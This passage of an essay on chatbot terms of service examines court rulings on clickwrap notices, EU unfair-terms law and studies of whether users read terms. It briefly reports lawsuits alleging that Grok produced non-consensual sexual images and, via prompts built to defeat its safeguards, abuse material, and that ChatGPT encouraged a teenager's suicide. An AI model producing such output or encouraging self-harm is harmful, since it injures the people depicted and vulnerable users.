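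Those exceptions are in the announcement but not in the policy, although the policy does include others, such as those for authorised security research and clearly labelled parody. The novelist has to rely on the word "needless" and on Anthropic's stated intentions. She is probably safe, but someone who reads only the contract wouldn't learn that Anthropic had considered her case.

Claude itself does most of the enforcing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that Claude may end extreme conversations on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. As Goa recounts, Anthropic first gave this ability to two Claude models in August 2025 as part of what it called exploratory work on "potential model welfare". Claude was to use it only as a last resort, after several refusals and attempts to change the subject had failed,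 and not if the user seemed at risk of harming themselves or someone else.

Sood (2026) points out in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users for cruelty. A general clause still lets Anthropic warn, throttle, limit, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of breaking any part of the policy.

If a man who spends an hour every evening insulting Claude for enjoyment accepts the policy, he agrees to stop. He doesn't agree to be kind to Claude or accept that it can suffer. Similarly, a tourist can follow a temple's rule about taking off her shoes without adopting its religion.

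He might object that the rule does rest on an assumption about Claude. Cruelty normally needs a victim, so if Claude feels nothing, he can't be cruel to it and can't break the rule. This argument is unlikely to work, because the rule also covers "abusive" behaviour, which is easier to recognise from the outside, and under contract law, words mean what a reasonable person would take them to mean. Such a person would see that Anthropic meant to prohibit an hour of insults every evening. The man can still believe that the rule protects nothing, as long as he follows it.

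Anthropic could hardly have asked users for more than compliance with the rule, since, according to EconoTimes, it is still examining whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration. Goa notes that Pope Leo XIV and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, have both publicly rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. Either of them could accept the rule and follow it without changing his mind. People might welcome the rule because they think habitual cruelty is bad for whoever practises it, or might not care because they would never behave that way anyway.

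So even when a provider turns a contested moral question into a rule for users, they can agree to follow the rule without committing to any answer to the question. The AI's behaviour also depends little on the contract, since Claude models could end abusive conversations for more than a year before this wording came into force.

### Political balance, which the contract leaves to the provider

Users at least agree to something specific about cruelty, but not about political even-handedness. Claude's constitution addresses how Claude should treat contested political questions, and Anthropic also discusses this in public statements. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) lists the company's work on measuring and preventing political bias among its election safeguards.

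The section on democratic processes in Anthropic's Usage Policy covers only users' conduct. For example, users mustn't spread false information about voting procedures or make automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin. Bias in Claude's own answers comes up only where Anthropic invites people to report outputs they find inaccurate, biased or harmful. The invitation doesn't define bias or commit the company to correcting it.

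Anthropic's figures suggest that these rules leave most political conversation untouched. In the company's analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, about 5.75 per cent of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, while about 0.002 per cent involved requests that broke the election rules. The gap is wide enough to support the conclusion, but the figures don't allow an exact comparison. The second amounts to only about five conversations in a sample of that size, and the first includes people who only wanted help with a government service, where balance hardly matters.

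In the same analysis, Anthropic found that people rarely asked Claude whom or what to vote for. They more often asked questions that could help them decide for themselves, such as where a candidate stands on an issue. For someone asking that, it matters which positions Claude mentions, in what order and in whose vocabulary. The user has promised not to use the answer to deceive other voters, but she hasn't agreed to any standard of balance, and Anthropic hasn't promised her one in the Usage Policy. Anthropic could have Claude start volunteering an opinion on abortion next month without changing the policy.

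## What courts take acceptance to prove

When an AI company asks a judge to enforce its terms, the disputed clause usually governs where or how users can bring claims. It might require them to sue in Texas or take complaints to a private arbitrator. If a user says she never agreed to this, the judge has to decide whether signing up created a contract before considering any claims about privacy or deepfakes. American courts have a fairly settled test for this, although they disagree about how strict it should be.

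### Conspicuous notice and unambiguous assent

The test goes back to *Specht v. Netscape* (2002). Netscape, an early browser maker, offered a free program called SmartDownload. Visitors pressed a button to download it, but the request to review and agree to a licence was further down the page, visible only if they scrolled. Some of them later sued, alleging that the program reported their downloads to Netscape, and the company invoked an arbitration clause in the licence. A federal appeals court in New York refused to enforce the clause because a reasonably prudent person wouldn't have known that the licence existed, so pressing the button couldn't show agreement to it. Zeidenberg, who resold ProCD's telephone listings, was in a weaker position because the licence appeared on his screen whenever he ran the software.

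The Ninth Circuit restated the test in April 2025 in *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC*. A company relying on a notice must show that the notice was reasonably conspicuous and that the user then did something that unambiguously signalled assent (Nelson, 2025).

Judges look at a notice's size, colour and position to decide whether it was conspicuous. They also consider the transaction, because people who open an account or enter a card number have more reason to expect terms than people who make a single purchase.

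For the second part, the notice must make clear to users which act counts as agreement. In *Chabolla*, the fitness subscription case, one notice began "By signing up you agree", but the button beside it was labelled "Continue". The court held that pressing the button didn't unambiguously show assent.

JustAnswer's website connects people with experts. The customers who sued had paid $1 to $5 to ask a question, and JustAnswer then enrolled them, under its terms, in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. The company kept changing its payment page, so the judges had to assess several versions. One customer saw a notice in small gray text on a gray background, some way from the "Start my trial" button. Another saw a notice in a better colour, but it was still small and not next to the button. The judges found that neither notice was conspicuous enough.

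Three more customers saw a button marked "Connect now" and a box that JustAnswer had already ticked, beside a sentence beginning "I agree". It was unclear whether they could untick the box. The page failed the second part of the test because nothing told them that pressing the button meant accepting the terms. Nelson noted that the result might have been different if the customers had ticked the box themselves.

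Nelson wrote the court's opinion, but also wrote separately to argue that the court's precedents on the second part were mistaken. In ordinary contract law, people can assent without anyone telling them which acts count as assent. Nelson preferred the approach of the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, which has enforced terms under an "I agree" with no "By clicking" before it.

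History supports Nelson, since Lucy never had to warn Zehmer that signing an agreement written on a restaurant bill would commit him to selling his farm. But Zehmer wrote out the agreement himself, whereas a website's users see only what the company shows them. The company can remove the doubt by adding a few words to the page, so it seems fair for the company to lose if it doesn't add them.

### Grok's two screens

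*Skaggs v. X.AI* applied this test to a chatbot in August 2026. Skaggs alleged that xAI had disclosed his private information to third parties, and xAI asked the court to move the case to northern Texas, as its terms required. Skaggs argued only that he had never received notice of this clause, not that it was unfair.

Judge Beth Labson Freeman agreed with xAI that this kind of transaction should lead a user to expect some terms to apply. People can use Grok without an account, but Skaggs opened one and kept returning with questions about sensitive matters. The remaining question was whether either screen had drawn his attention to the terms.

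xAI described the notice on the sign-up page as a prominent banner directly beneath every sign-up button. As PPC Land recounts, Freeman replied that "calling something 'a prominent banner' does not make it so", and considered how a new user would read down the page. He chooses one of the four buttons, and the other three no longer matter to him. Even if he chooses the lowest, the next line is for people who already have an account. He has no reason to read past it to the gray sentence at the bottom.

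xAI also pointed out that the links in that sentence were white on black. Freeman was more interested in how they compared with the light gray words around them, and found little contrast. The heading "Create your account" was white too, and it wasn't a link, so the colour didn't tell users that they could click. The only colourful thing on the page was Google's logo, near the middle of the screen.

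xAI told the court that the notice on the chat screen was directly beneath the query box. Freeman called this "patently untrue" because only empty space was directly beneath the box. Users could type and send a question without anything drawing their attention to the bottom of the page, where the links weren't underlined. If sending one message from that screen didn't show agreement, neither did sending messages for a year.

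Freeman therefore held that neither screen had formed a contract, and the case stayed in California. In that order, Freeman didn't decide whether xAI had mishandled anyone's data.

Goldman thinks xAI could easily have avoided this result, for example by putting the sentence above the buttons or requiring a second click. Rob Freund, a lawyer quoted by PPC Land, says a mandatory checkbox would have avoided the dispute about design. If xAI added one, the next user in Skaggs's position would probably have a contract with the company, but would know no more than Skaggs did about how Grok answers questions.

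### Different answers for Grok and X

A second California judge reached the same conclusion in October. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) describes *Rose v. SpaceXAI*, whose title uses a later name for xAI. Devin Rose opened a free Grok account in March 2025 and paid $30 in July for a month of SuperGrok. He alleges that the subscription renewed without clear warning and was too difficult to cancel, and that xAI charged him for three more months. xAI wanted an arbitrator to hear the case.

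The arbitration clause let users opt out by emailing the company within 30 days of creating an account. Under that wording, Rose's opt-out period ended about three months before he first paid xAI.

Judge Noël Wise adopted Freeman's reasoning, since the sign-up screen was identical. xAI replied that its page was uncluttered, so a reasonable user would see all of it. Wise accepted that a simple page can help people notice muted text. But in the appeal rulings xAI cited, users also had to acknowledge the terms explicitly, which xAI hadn't asked Rose to do. Goldman (2026), in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, doubts that those precedents are as decisive as Wise suggested, but sees another possible flaw in the page. The notice begins "By continuing", while the buttons are labelled "Sign up with" and the name of a service, a mismatch similar to the one in *Chabolla*.

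ChatGPT's notice avoids this problem because it states that sending a message counts as accepting the terms, and users do send messages. However, lawyers at FKKS point out that the notice is easy to miss.

A week before the ruling in *Rose*, a federal judge in New York enforced the terms of X, a social network in the same group of companies. In *Chen v. X Corp.*, a man whose account X had closed sued without a lawyer, and X asked to move the case to Texas. When he joined, the sign-up page had a blue, underlined link to the terms near the "Create My Account" button, and a note that creating an account meant agreeing to them. The terms let X change them and treated continued use after notice as acceptance. In October 2024 he pressed "Got It" on a pop-up about an update that contained the clause sending disputes to Texas. He disputed none of this, and the judge sent the case to Texas.

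A visible link explains part of the difference between *Chen* and the Grok cases. The pop-up is harder to defend. Goldman points out that nothing on it told users that "Got It" signalled assent, and suspects that a competent lawyer might have persuaded an impartial judge to reject it. People also say "got it" to acknowledge a rule they disagree with.

Goldman had a similar doubt about *Taddeo-Waite v. X Corp.*, another case in which the user had no lawyer and X won. Goldman (2025) notes in *Twitter's TOS Formation Upheld* that X gave the court what looked like a carefully cropped picture of its notice, and that the judge didn't ask to see the whole page. Someone who counted X's wins without knowing this might think courts had examined its terms more closely than they had.

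The "Got it" button came up again in a proposed class action over sexualised images that Grok made of people without their consent. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI wanted this case in Texas too, and argued that the three plaintiffs who used X had each pressed the button twice and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers answered that xAI had produced no screenshot of either of its sign-up screens and hadn't shown which one each plaintiff saw. One plaintiff had joined in March 2009, under terms with no clause binding him to later versions. A fourth plaintiff apparently didn't use X. According to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, the judge refused to pause the case or move it.

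Ashley St. Clair had less success with a similar complaint. She sued xAI in New York in January 2026, alleging that Grok had made sexually explicit images of her. She had an X account, and xAI invoked the Texas clause. St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that the terms didn't apply because she was suing over pictures made of her without her consent, not her own use of the platform. But she conceded in court that she had seen the terms, and in June the New York judge enforced the clause. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports that the judge also refused to delay moving the case while she challenged the transfer in a higher court.

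xAI had meanwhile brought its own case in Texas, *X.AI v. St. Clair*, which was before a federal judge there in October. It argues that she broke the terms by suing in New York. In Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*, a summary of the filings, St. Clair calls this "jurisdictional bullying" and an attempt to turn the clause into a weapon against her own lawsuit.

Her objection is stronger as a moral argument than it proved to be in the New York court. Most people who open a social media account are thinking about what they will post and read there. If St. Clair's allegations are true, the chatbot harmed her in a way unrelated to anything she asked it for, and it could have done the same to someone with no account. Still, enforcing the Texas clause settles only which court hears her complaint. The New York judge could move the case without finding that she had agreed to the images.

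### Terms that a company can change at will

Even a ticked box may not be enough if the company keeps too much freedom for itself. In *Trimble v. Entrata*, decided two days before *Skaggs*, tenants complained about ResidentPortal's fee for paying rent online. They had ticked a box accepting its terms, which included an arbitration clause, and nobody disputed that ticking the box counted as acceptance. The tenants argued that the company had promised them nothing in return.

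An American contract normally requires each side to give or promise something. If I promise to sell you my bicycle on Friday unless I change my mind, I haven't committed to anything, and lawyers call my promise illusory. ResidentPortal's terms bound visitors to whatever version was in effect on the day they visited. The company could change the terms without notice, so it could drop its own promise to arbitrate at any time.

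With one judge dissenting, a panel of the Fourth Circuit, an appeals court on the east coast, held that the promise was illusory under Maryland law and refused to send the tenants to arbitration. The company said that tenants could reject a new version of the terms by staying off the site. But they had to visit the site to find out that the terms had changed, and visiting counted as acceptance. The box tenants ticked before each payment didn't help the company, because the terms already bound them from the moment they arrived on the site.

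Goldman thinks a clause that allows changes without actual notice is toxic to the whole agreement. *Chen* is consistent with that view, since X did at least show its users a pop-up. A chatbot company that wants its new terms to hold should therefore tell users about them. It has no similar reason to announce a change in how the chatbot behaves, if it never promised that behavior. *Trimble* protects users from unannounced changes to the contract, but many of the changes they might want to know about are not changes to the contract.

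### Acceptance as a defence

So far, companies have used acceptance of their terms to choose where and how a dispute is heard. They also use it to argue that they did nothing wrong, or that the user did something wrong.

A class action filed in May 2026 accuses OpenAI of passing the contents of people's ChatGPT queries to Meta and Google through tracking software. Consent is a recognised defence to privacy claims of this kind, and OpenAI argued in 2026 that a user had consented to disclosures through its privacy policy. Acceptance has to prove more here than under the Texas clause, because the defence succeeds only if the user permitted the disclosures she is complaining about.

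Judges have been wary of reading general policies so broadly. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), people who used Chrome without synchronising it to a Google account complained that it still sent Google their data. Google pointed to its general privacy policy, but a separate notice for Chrome suggested that their data wouldn't be sent unless they synchronised. The Ninth Circuit revived the case because the trial judge should have asked whether a reasonable user who read the disclosures would have understood that she was consenting to this particular practice. ChatGPT users could ask the same about any sharing of their data that OpenAI defends by pointing to its policy. If the policy mentioned sharing data with vendors, for instance, a court would have to consider whether an ordinary reader would take that to include the text of a question about her health.

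OpenAI relied on its terms differently in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT for months about his plans. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and said he had broken its rules, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and barred everyone from using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also cited the clause in which users accept that they rely on its output at their own risk.

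The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to behave. He seems right about what a usage policy can show. A rule against discussing self-harm with a chatbot governs the user's conduct, but only the provider can decide how the chatbot should respond when a teenager breaks the rule. OpenAI's argument may still matter legally, because courts often consider an injured person's own conduct when assigning responsibility.

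The user's age also matters. California generally lets minors cancel their contracts, so a 16-year-old might have been free to undo the agreement a company relies on against him. Bot Mutiny mentions another suit, filed in October 2026 for two children in Hawaii, which alleges that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law.

xAI has gone further and sued a user. According to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, this seems to be the first time an AI company has sued someone over what its own system produced. xAI alleges that a South Carolina man broke its terms by using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* adds that xAI is relying on a clause that requires users to cover the company's losses, and wants him to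 pay for the lawsuits that victims have brought against it.

If xAI wins, the user's acceptance of its terms will have determined who pays for some of what Grok produces. That would give legal effect to the kind of clause that Pandit and colleagues criticised for making users responsible for outputs they don't fully control, though the user's alleged conduct in this case was extreme. It still wouldn't mean that he had accepted Grok's values, because xAI's complaint depends on the claim that he made Grok do what the company had tried to prevent. His agreement with xAI also can't waive the claims of the people in the images.

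### Terms that fail in Europe even if the consumer accepted them

Notice also matters in European law, but consumers have a second protection. The Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 covers terms that a business drafted in advance and a consumer had no chance to influence, including nearly everything in a chatbot's terms of service. Under Article 3, such a term is unfair if it goes against good faith and causes a significant imbalance between the two sides' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract still does if it can work without that term.

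The EU's Court of Justice explained both parts in *Aziz* (2013), a Spanish mortgage case. To find an imbalance, judges compare the consumer's position under the term with the position national law would otherwise give her. To assess good faith, they ask whether a business dealing fairly with the consumer could reasonably assume she would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations.

A European judge can accept that a consumer agreed to a term and still ask whether she would have agreed if she had been able to negotiate it. American judges can strike out unconscionable terms, as the New York court did with Gateway's arbitration fee, but the courts in *Skaggs* and *Rose* never reached the question of unconscionability.

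*Océano Grupo* (2000), an earlier European case, involved a clause much like xAI's. Spanish companies had sold encyclopaedias on instalments and sued customers in Barcelona for late payment, as the contracts allowed, although none of the customers lived there. The Court of Justice held that this kind of clause was unfair, and that a national judge could raise the point even if the consumer hadn't, since many people don't know their rights or can't afford to defend them. A Spanish consumer in Skaggs's position who had ticked a large, bright box could therefore still challenge a clause that sent him to a court in Texas.

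The directive applies more directly to an AI's behaviour than the American rulings do. Its annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a business change the characteristics of its product or service without a valid reason. Suppose a provider's terms let it change its assistant in any way, for any reason, and it made a neutral assistant partisan. A subscriber in Lyon could argue that the clause was unfair, even though she had accepted it.

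But the directive also has an exception that could protect providers. Judges can't assess the fairness of terms that define the main subject matter of the contract, or whether the price is adequate, as long as those terms are in plain, intelligible language. For example, a subscriber to a conservative magazine can't challenge its conservatism as an unfair term. A provider that clearly described its assistant's political approach in the contract could argue that this approach was part of the main subject matter. Most providers don't have that argument because they leave the description out. Even if the subscriber in Lyon won, the court would have decided only that the provider couldn't rely on its clause, not how an AI ought to talk about politics.

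### Which of the four claims the rulings address

Nearly all these rulings concern the first claim, that the terms legally bind the user, and most concern only one clause. A judge who sends a case to Texas has decided that the user is bound by a choice of court. The judge doesn't consider whether the user also consented in the moral sense, because the test depends on the notice and what the user did after it. A user who resented the notice but clicked anyway and one who was happy to agree are equally bound.

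The privacy defence comes nearer to the second claim, since it depends on whether the user permitted a particular practice. If a reasonable reader of the policy wouldn't have understood that the company would share the user's questions, it is hard to see how accepting the policy could give the company moral permission to share them. If a reasonable reader would have understood this, a court may find that the user consented even if she never opened the policy, though people who side with Solove would still doubt that she consented.

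None of these courts treated acceptance as approval of an AI's behaviour, or as recognition of a company's right to choose its AI's values. The closest remark comes from a commentator, Goldman, who jokes that anyone who chooses to use Grok extensively has put themselves in a "caveat emptor" (buyer beware) situation. That remark is about risk, and a person can accept the risk of using a product without approving of how it behaves.

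Under the courts' own test, a company would have trouble showing that users who accepted its terms also consented to its AI's values. In *Godun* the judges quoted the rule that both sides must agree "upon the same thing in the same sense". The sentence on Grok's sign-up page would have given notice only of the terms of service and the privacy policy, even if it had appeared in large type above the buttons. For pressing a button to count as assent to the AI's values, the company would have to tell users on that page that pressing it meant accepting those values.

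## Whether users read or understand the terms

Courts ask whether a reasonable user would have noticed the terms, so judges don't need to know how many users open them. That number matters more to people who think that a few careful readers keep the terms fair for everyone, or that users must understand what they consent to. Most research on how many users read terms concerns software licences, social networks and privacy policies, and the best-known studies predate ChatGPT.

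### Software shoppers who opened the licence

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) studied what people did instead of asking them. A research company had recruited American households that let it record every web page they visited and how long they stayed. From the January 2007 records, the researchers selected visits by 45,091 households to the websites of 66 companies that sold software online or gave it away.

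The researchers counted anyone who had a licence page open for at least a second as a reader. Even by this generous standard, people opened the licence in only 55 of 120,545 visits to software retailers, or about 0.05 per cent. Many visitors may just have been looking around, so the researchers also counted people who had started to pay, combining each person's visits to a company over the month. Six out of 3,534 had opened the licence, or 0.17 per cent, the highest share found among retail shoppers. The share was slightly higher for free software, at up to 0.63 per cent, perhaps because people suspected a catch.

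Few of these readers can have finished the licence. Half of those who opened a retailer's licence spent 29 seconds or less on it, but the average licence, at about 2,300 words, takes eight to ten minutes to read. The published version of the study, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), covered 90 companies and again found only one or two readers per 1,000 shoppers.

The 2009 study left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" at the checkout. Its figures therefore describe people who could ignore the licence, as visitors can with a browsewrap, and don't show how many people read a clickwrap.

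### Too few readers to protect everyone else

Schwartz and Wilde argued that if enough customers pay attention to a company's terms, the company has to offer everyone good ones. Bakos and colleagues interpreted Schwartz and Wilde's example as requiring 20 to 30 per cent of customers to do so, and made a separate estimate for software. Software buyers want a licence to include free maintenance and support, among other things. Companies that sold a year of support separately charged roughly a quarter of the product's price, so the researchers assumed that support cost about a fifth of the product's price to provide.

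Suppose a program sells for $50, copies cost almost nothing to make, and support costs $10 per buyer. With 1,000 buyers, the company earns $40,000 if the licence includes support. Without support, it earns $50 from each buyer who stays, so it makes more money unless at least 200 buyers, a fifth of the total, notice and leave. That share is about 200 times the share of shoppers who opened a licence. If only two buyers in 1,000 read the licence, their leaving would cost the company $100, so they can protect the others only from losing something that costs the company less than about ten cents per buyer.

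People might learn about bad terms without opening a licence, so the researchers also checked visits to 25 popular consumer and technology sites. In 148,552 shopping sessions, three shoppers viewed material about licence terms on those sites. Two downloaded a program that analyses licences, and the third followed a reference to a mock licence.

The study did not test whether concern for reputation restrains companies, which can happen even when very few people read the terms. In February 2009 a consumer site noticed that Facebook had changed its terms to users' disadvantage. Major news outlets covered the story, and Facebook changed the terms again. A well-known chatbot company probably faces more of this pressure than an obscure software firm, and a journalist can read its behaviour document as easily as its contract. But publicity works best against terms that nearly everyone dislikes.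 When users disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion, a press campaign may just move the chatbot's answers closer to the journalists' own views.

### The social network that wanted a kidney

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invented a social network called NameDrop and had 543 undergraduates sign up for it. Using a quick-join option, 74 per cent accepted the privacy policy without opening it. All 543 then saw the terms of service, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read. They spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93 per cent accepted. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. The researchers concluded that 98 per cent had missed these clauses.

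*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022) reports a 2017 repeat of the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. This time NameDrop's terms required users to give up a kidney, which a surgeon would remove within six months at the user's expense. Users who could not spare a kidney would have to give up another body part, such as an arm or an eyeball. The terms were 4,741 words long, and half of the participants spent 32 seconds or less on them. Eighty-three per cent accepted, and only four people mentioned the organ clause when asked whether they had any concerns.

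The researchers inferred that participants who didn't mention the clause had missed it, but some may have seen it and taken it for a joke. Participants also believed they were trying out a site before its launch and knew they could delete their accounts afterwards, so they had less reason to be careful than people joining a real network. Still, the reading times don't depend on what participants wrote, and hardly anybody can find one clause among 4,741 words in half a minute.

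The experiments don't refute every defense of unread terms. Llewellyn's blanket assent excludes "indecent" terms, and no court would enforce a term that required someone to give up a kidney. But the experiments show that a high acceptance rate is almost no evidence of endorsement. If most people will accept terms that take away their children, a provider can't infer from its own acceptance rate that users like its AI's politics.

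### What people say about their reading

Many more people report reading the terms in surveys. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 US adults, 56 per cent said they always, almost always or often agreed to privacy policies without reading them, 22 per cent said they sometimes did, and 18 per cent said they rarely or never did (McClain, Faverio and colleagues, 2023, *How Americans View Data Privacy*). If those answers are accurate, the last group would be almost large enough for the informed-minority argument.

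Probably far fewer users read the terms than say they do. In the second NameDrop study, 33 per cent of participants said they often joined services without reading the terms, but 78 per cent had just accepted NameDrop's privacy policy without opening it. Participants also claimed to have spent around 15 minutes reading YouTube's privacy policy when they signed up. Those who did open NameDrop's policy, which was over 7,000 words long, spent a median of 24 seconds on it.

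Pew's respondents had little reason to exaggerate some of their other answers. Sixty-nine per cent saw privacy policies as just something to get past, and 70 per cent of those who had heard of AI had little or no confidence that companies would use it responsibly in their products. Since most Americans regularly click "agree" without reading the terms, and most of those who know about AI distrust the companies using it, many people must do both. A provider that treats acceptance of its terms as a sign of trust would count some of these people as supporters.

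### Whether skipping the terms is reasonable

In 2008 McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long people would need if they did what regulators expected of them. A typical policy on 75 popular websites had about 2,500 words, or ten minutes' reading. They estimated that the average American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours. That is 40 minutes a day, over half the time people then spent online. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, a figure that later writers still repeat, but its detailed calculation gives 244.)

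Somebody who uses only three chatbots could probably read all their terms in an afternoon, but she would need a reason to. She can't negotiate the terms, so reading them helps only if it might lead her to go elsewhere or use the service differently. Suppose the terms take 20 minutes to read and she values that time at $5. If reading them has a 1 in 200 chance of saving her $200, it is worth $1 to her on average, and she is better off skipping them.

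If this is roughly how people decide, many who don't read the terms are behaving sensibly. A defender of form contracts could say that these people have chosen to take the risk, and a critic could answer that no system of consent should depend on people wasting their time. Either way, skipping the terms shows what a user thinks about reading them but hardly anything about her view of their contents. The terms barely mention the AI's values, so she has even less reason to read them to learn about those.

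### Clearer, shorter and more prominent terms

Many terms are badly written as well as long. Kang and McCosker found that the terms of the 13 platforms they studied ranged from about 2,000 words for Mastodon to 7,400 for TikTok and Reddit, and that most would take an adult 15 to 30 minutes to read. Readers would need some college education to understand them, according to most of the readability formulas used. Vague expressions, such as "may" and "third parties", made up 3 to 7 per cent of the words.

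These measurements are rough. One formula rated YouTube's terms as suitable for a ten-year-old, while another put them at college level. Counting "may" as vague also penalises clear sentences such as "You may cancel at any time". Kang and McCosker didn't test whether anyone understood the terms, and their sample included no AI chatbots.

Shorter documents don't necessarily save people as much effort as one would expect. McDonald and Cranor asked 212 people to look up five simple facts in one of six privacy policies, such as whether the company could put them on a marketing list. The longest policy was nearly seven times as long as the shortest, but the median times for the six ranged only from 18 to 26 minutes.

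Making terms more prominent has had mixed results. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch summarise several experiments, including one in which none of the 120 people using a fake search engine clicked on the link to its policy. Marotta-Wurgler and Chen found in 2012 that clickwraps didn't make people engage more with the terms, which suggests that the 2009 study of shoppers would have found few readers even if it had included clickwraps. But in a 2013 experiment, people who saw a 451-word policy on the screen looked at it for close to a minute, whereas almost 80 per cent of those given only a link never opened it. People do seem to read some of a short text when it is put in front of them.

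People who read a notice may still not understand more than they did before. In an experiment published in 2016, Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton found that simplified privacy notices had little or no effect on people's comprehension or their willingness to disclose personal information. Obar (2016) offers a likely explanation in a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner. People join a social network to see their friends, and any notice, however well written, delays them. Obar suggests that people get help with consent, as they do with tax returns, which millions of Canadians manage to file each year.

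*The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes telling people only about the terms that would surprise them. Companies would first find out what consumers expect the contract to contain. They could then enforce unexpected, unfavourable terms only if those terms appeared in a standard warning box, with the most important first. An AI provider could use such a box to warn that its assistant favours advertisers. Deciding what belongs in the box would be harder when users' expectations conflict. If half of users expect an assistant to say which candidate is better and half expect it to refuse, either policy will surprise half of them.

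### What is known about AI users

No one seems to have counted how many chatbot users open the terms, as has been done for software shoppers. Davidson and colleagues say it is well known that users tend not to read terms, and think updates probably go unread too, but they studied the documents rather than the users. The software shoppers were less likely to open the licences of companies with large revenues, which would suggest that few people read OpenAI's or Google's terms. However, they were more likely to open the licences of companies listed on the stock market, so the evidence about well-known companies is mixed.

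Chatbot users may have more reason to read the terms than software shoppers did. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey of 300 ChatGPT users, 47 per cent said they had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35 per cent their finances. Informed consent was one of the few factors that affected how appropriate they found a use of chat data. So users can think informed consent matters even if they rarely read the terms.

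Using an AI assistant frequently doesn't guarantee understanding how it works either. In *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of people who use ChatGPT at work, participants judged only 36 per cent of statements about ChatGPT correctly, although more than half used it at least several times a week. The statements tested their knowledge of ChatGPT, not of its terms.

The documents may also be getting harder to understand. Pandit and colleagues cite an analysis of 11 AI providers' privacy policies that found they had grown longer and vaguer over time.

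### Language models that summarise terms

Chatbots themselves could help with the problem, since people use them to summarise long documents. *Demo: TOSense* (2025) describes a browser extension that uses a language model to answer questions about a site's terms, and criticises earlier tools for expecting too much engagement from users. But TOSense users still have to ask a question, and a person who has never heard of arbitration won't ask whether she is giving up her right to sue.

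A summary also can't be clearer than its source without adding something. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) explains that language models can simplify legal language, collect details scattered across a policy, and flag vague or contradictory clauses, but aren't meant to settle what an ambiguous clause means. For example, a model can restate in plain words a clause saying that Anthropic may block some of Claude's answers, but that clause doesn't specify which ones.

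Sometimes the document leaves out what the user needs to know. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all six of the AI developers it examined trained their systems on users' chats. This was not in Amazon's written privacy policies, and the researchers had to rely on a notice in the chatbot's interface. A user who read an accurate summary of those policies would not have learned about the training.

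The same goes for an AI's values, because a summary of the terms would leave out what the terms leave out. A better tool would also summarise the behaviour document. Before signing up, the librarian could then ask whether the assistant will write a tobacco company's business plan without comment, and get an answer in seconds. She could learn about value choices that she might never notice in ordinary use. However, she would have to trust whoever made the summary, and a provider whose chatbot explains its own rules has an interest in making them sound reasonable. She could also understand the answer without approving of it.

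### Agents that accept terms for their users

An AI agent that opens accounts for its user could accept the terms without her reading even a summary. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for how agents should give consent, points out that an agent can check a policy clause by clause every time it acts and keep a record of its reasoning. Present systems don't require this. The paper describes one company's sign-up system, which blocked people until they accepted the latest terms so that the company could later prove which version each person had accepted. Such a system would record an agent's acceptance whether or not the agent had checked the terms.

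Careful agents could revive the informed-minority argument. Suppose a fifth of a company's customers told their agents to refuse any service that sells health data. The company would risk losing all of those customers if it added a clause allowing such sales, and this deterrent would also benefit customers without agents. This would work only if the agents checked the terms reliably and their users let them turn down services the users wanted.

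It is less certain when an AI agent's acceptance would bind its user. A human agent can commit the person she works for, within the limits of her authority. *Delegation Rights* (2026) likewise treats an AI agent's authority as coming from the account holder and limited to what the account holder has permitted. But *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) cautions that traditional ideas of intent and consent are hard to apply to autonomous systems, and proposes a way for companies to verify what a user has authorised.

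*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses what happens when a customer disowns a consent that her agent gave. It compares this with *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a chatbot misstated the airline's terms. The difference is that the customer now bears the risk. The paper proposes that the company's system check each request against the agent's instructions, and either refuse anything the customer hadn't authorised or refer it back to her.

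Critics of online consent object that users don't understand the terms they accept, and even a properly authorised agent may not fix this. Suppose a journalist tells her agent to find a cheap transcription service and accept the usual terms, and the agent accepts a clause that lets the company keep her recordings. Barnett could say that she consented, because she knowingly let the agent commit her. But she understands the clause no better than if she had ticked the box herself without reading the terms. If the agent asks her about the clause first, she can make an informed decision, but this takes some of the attention she was trying to save.

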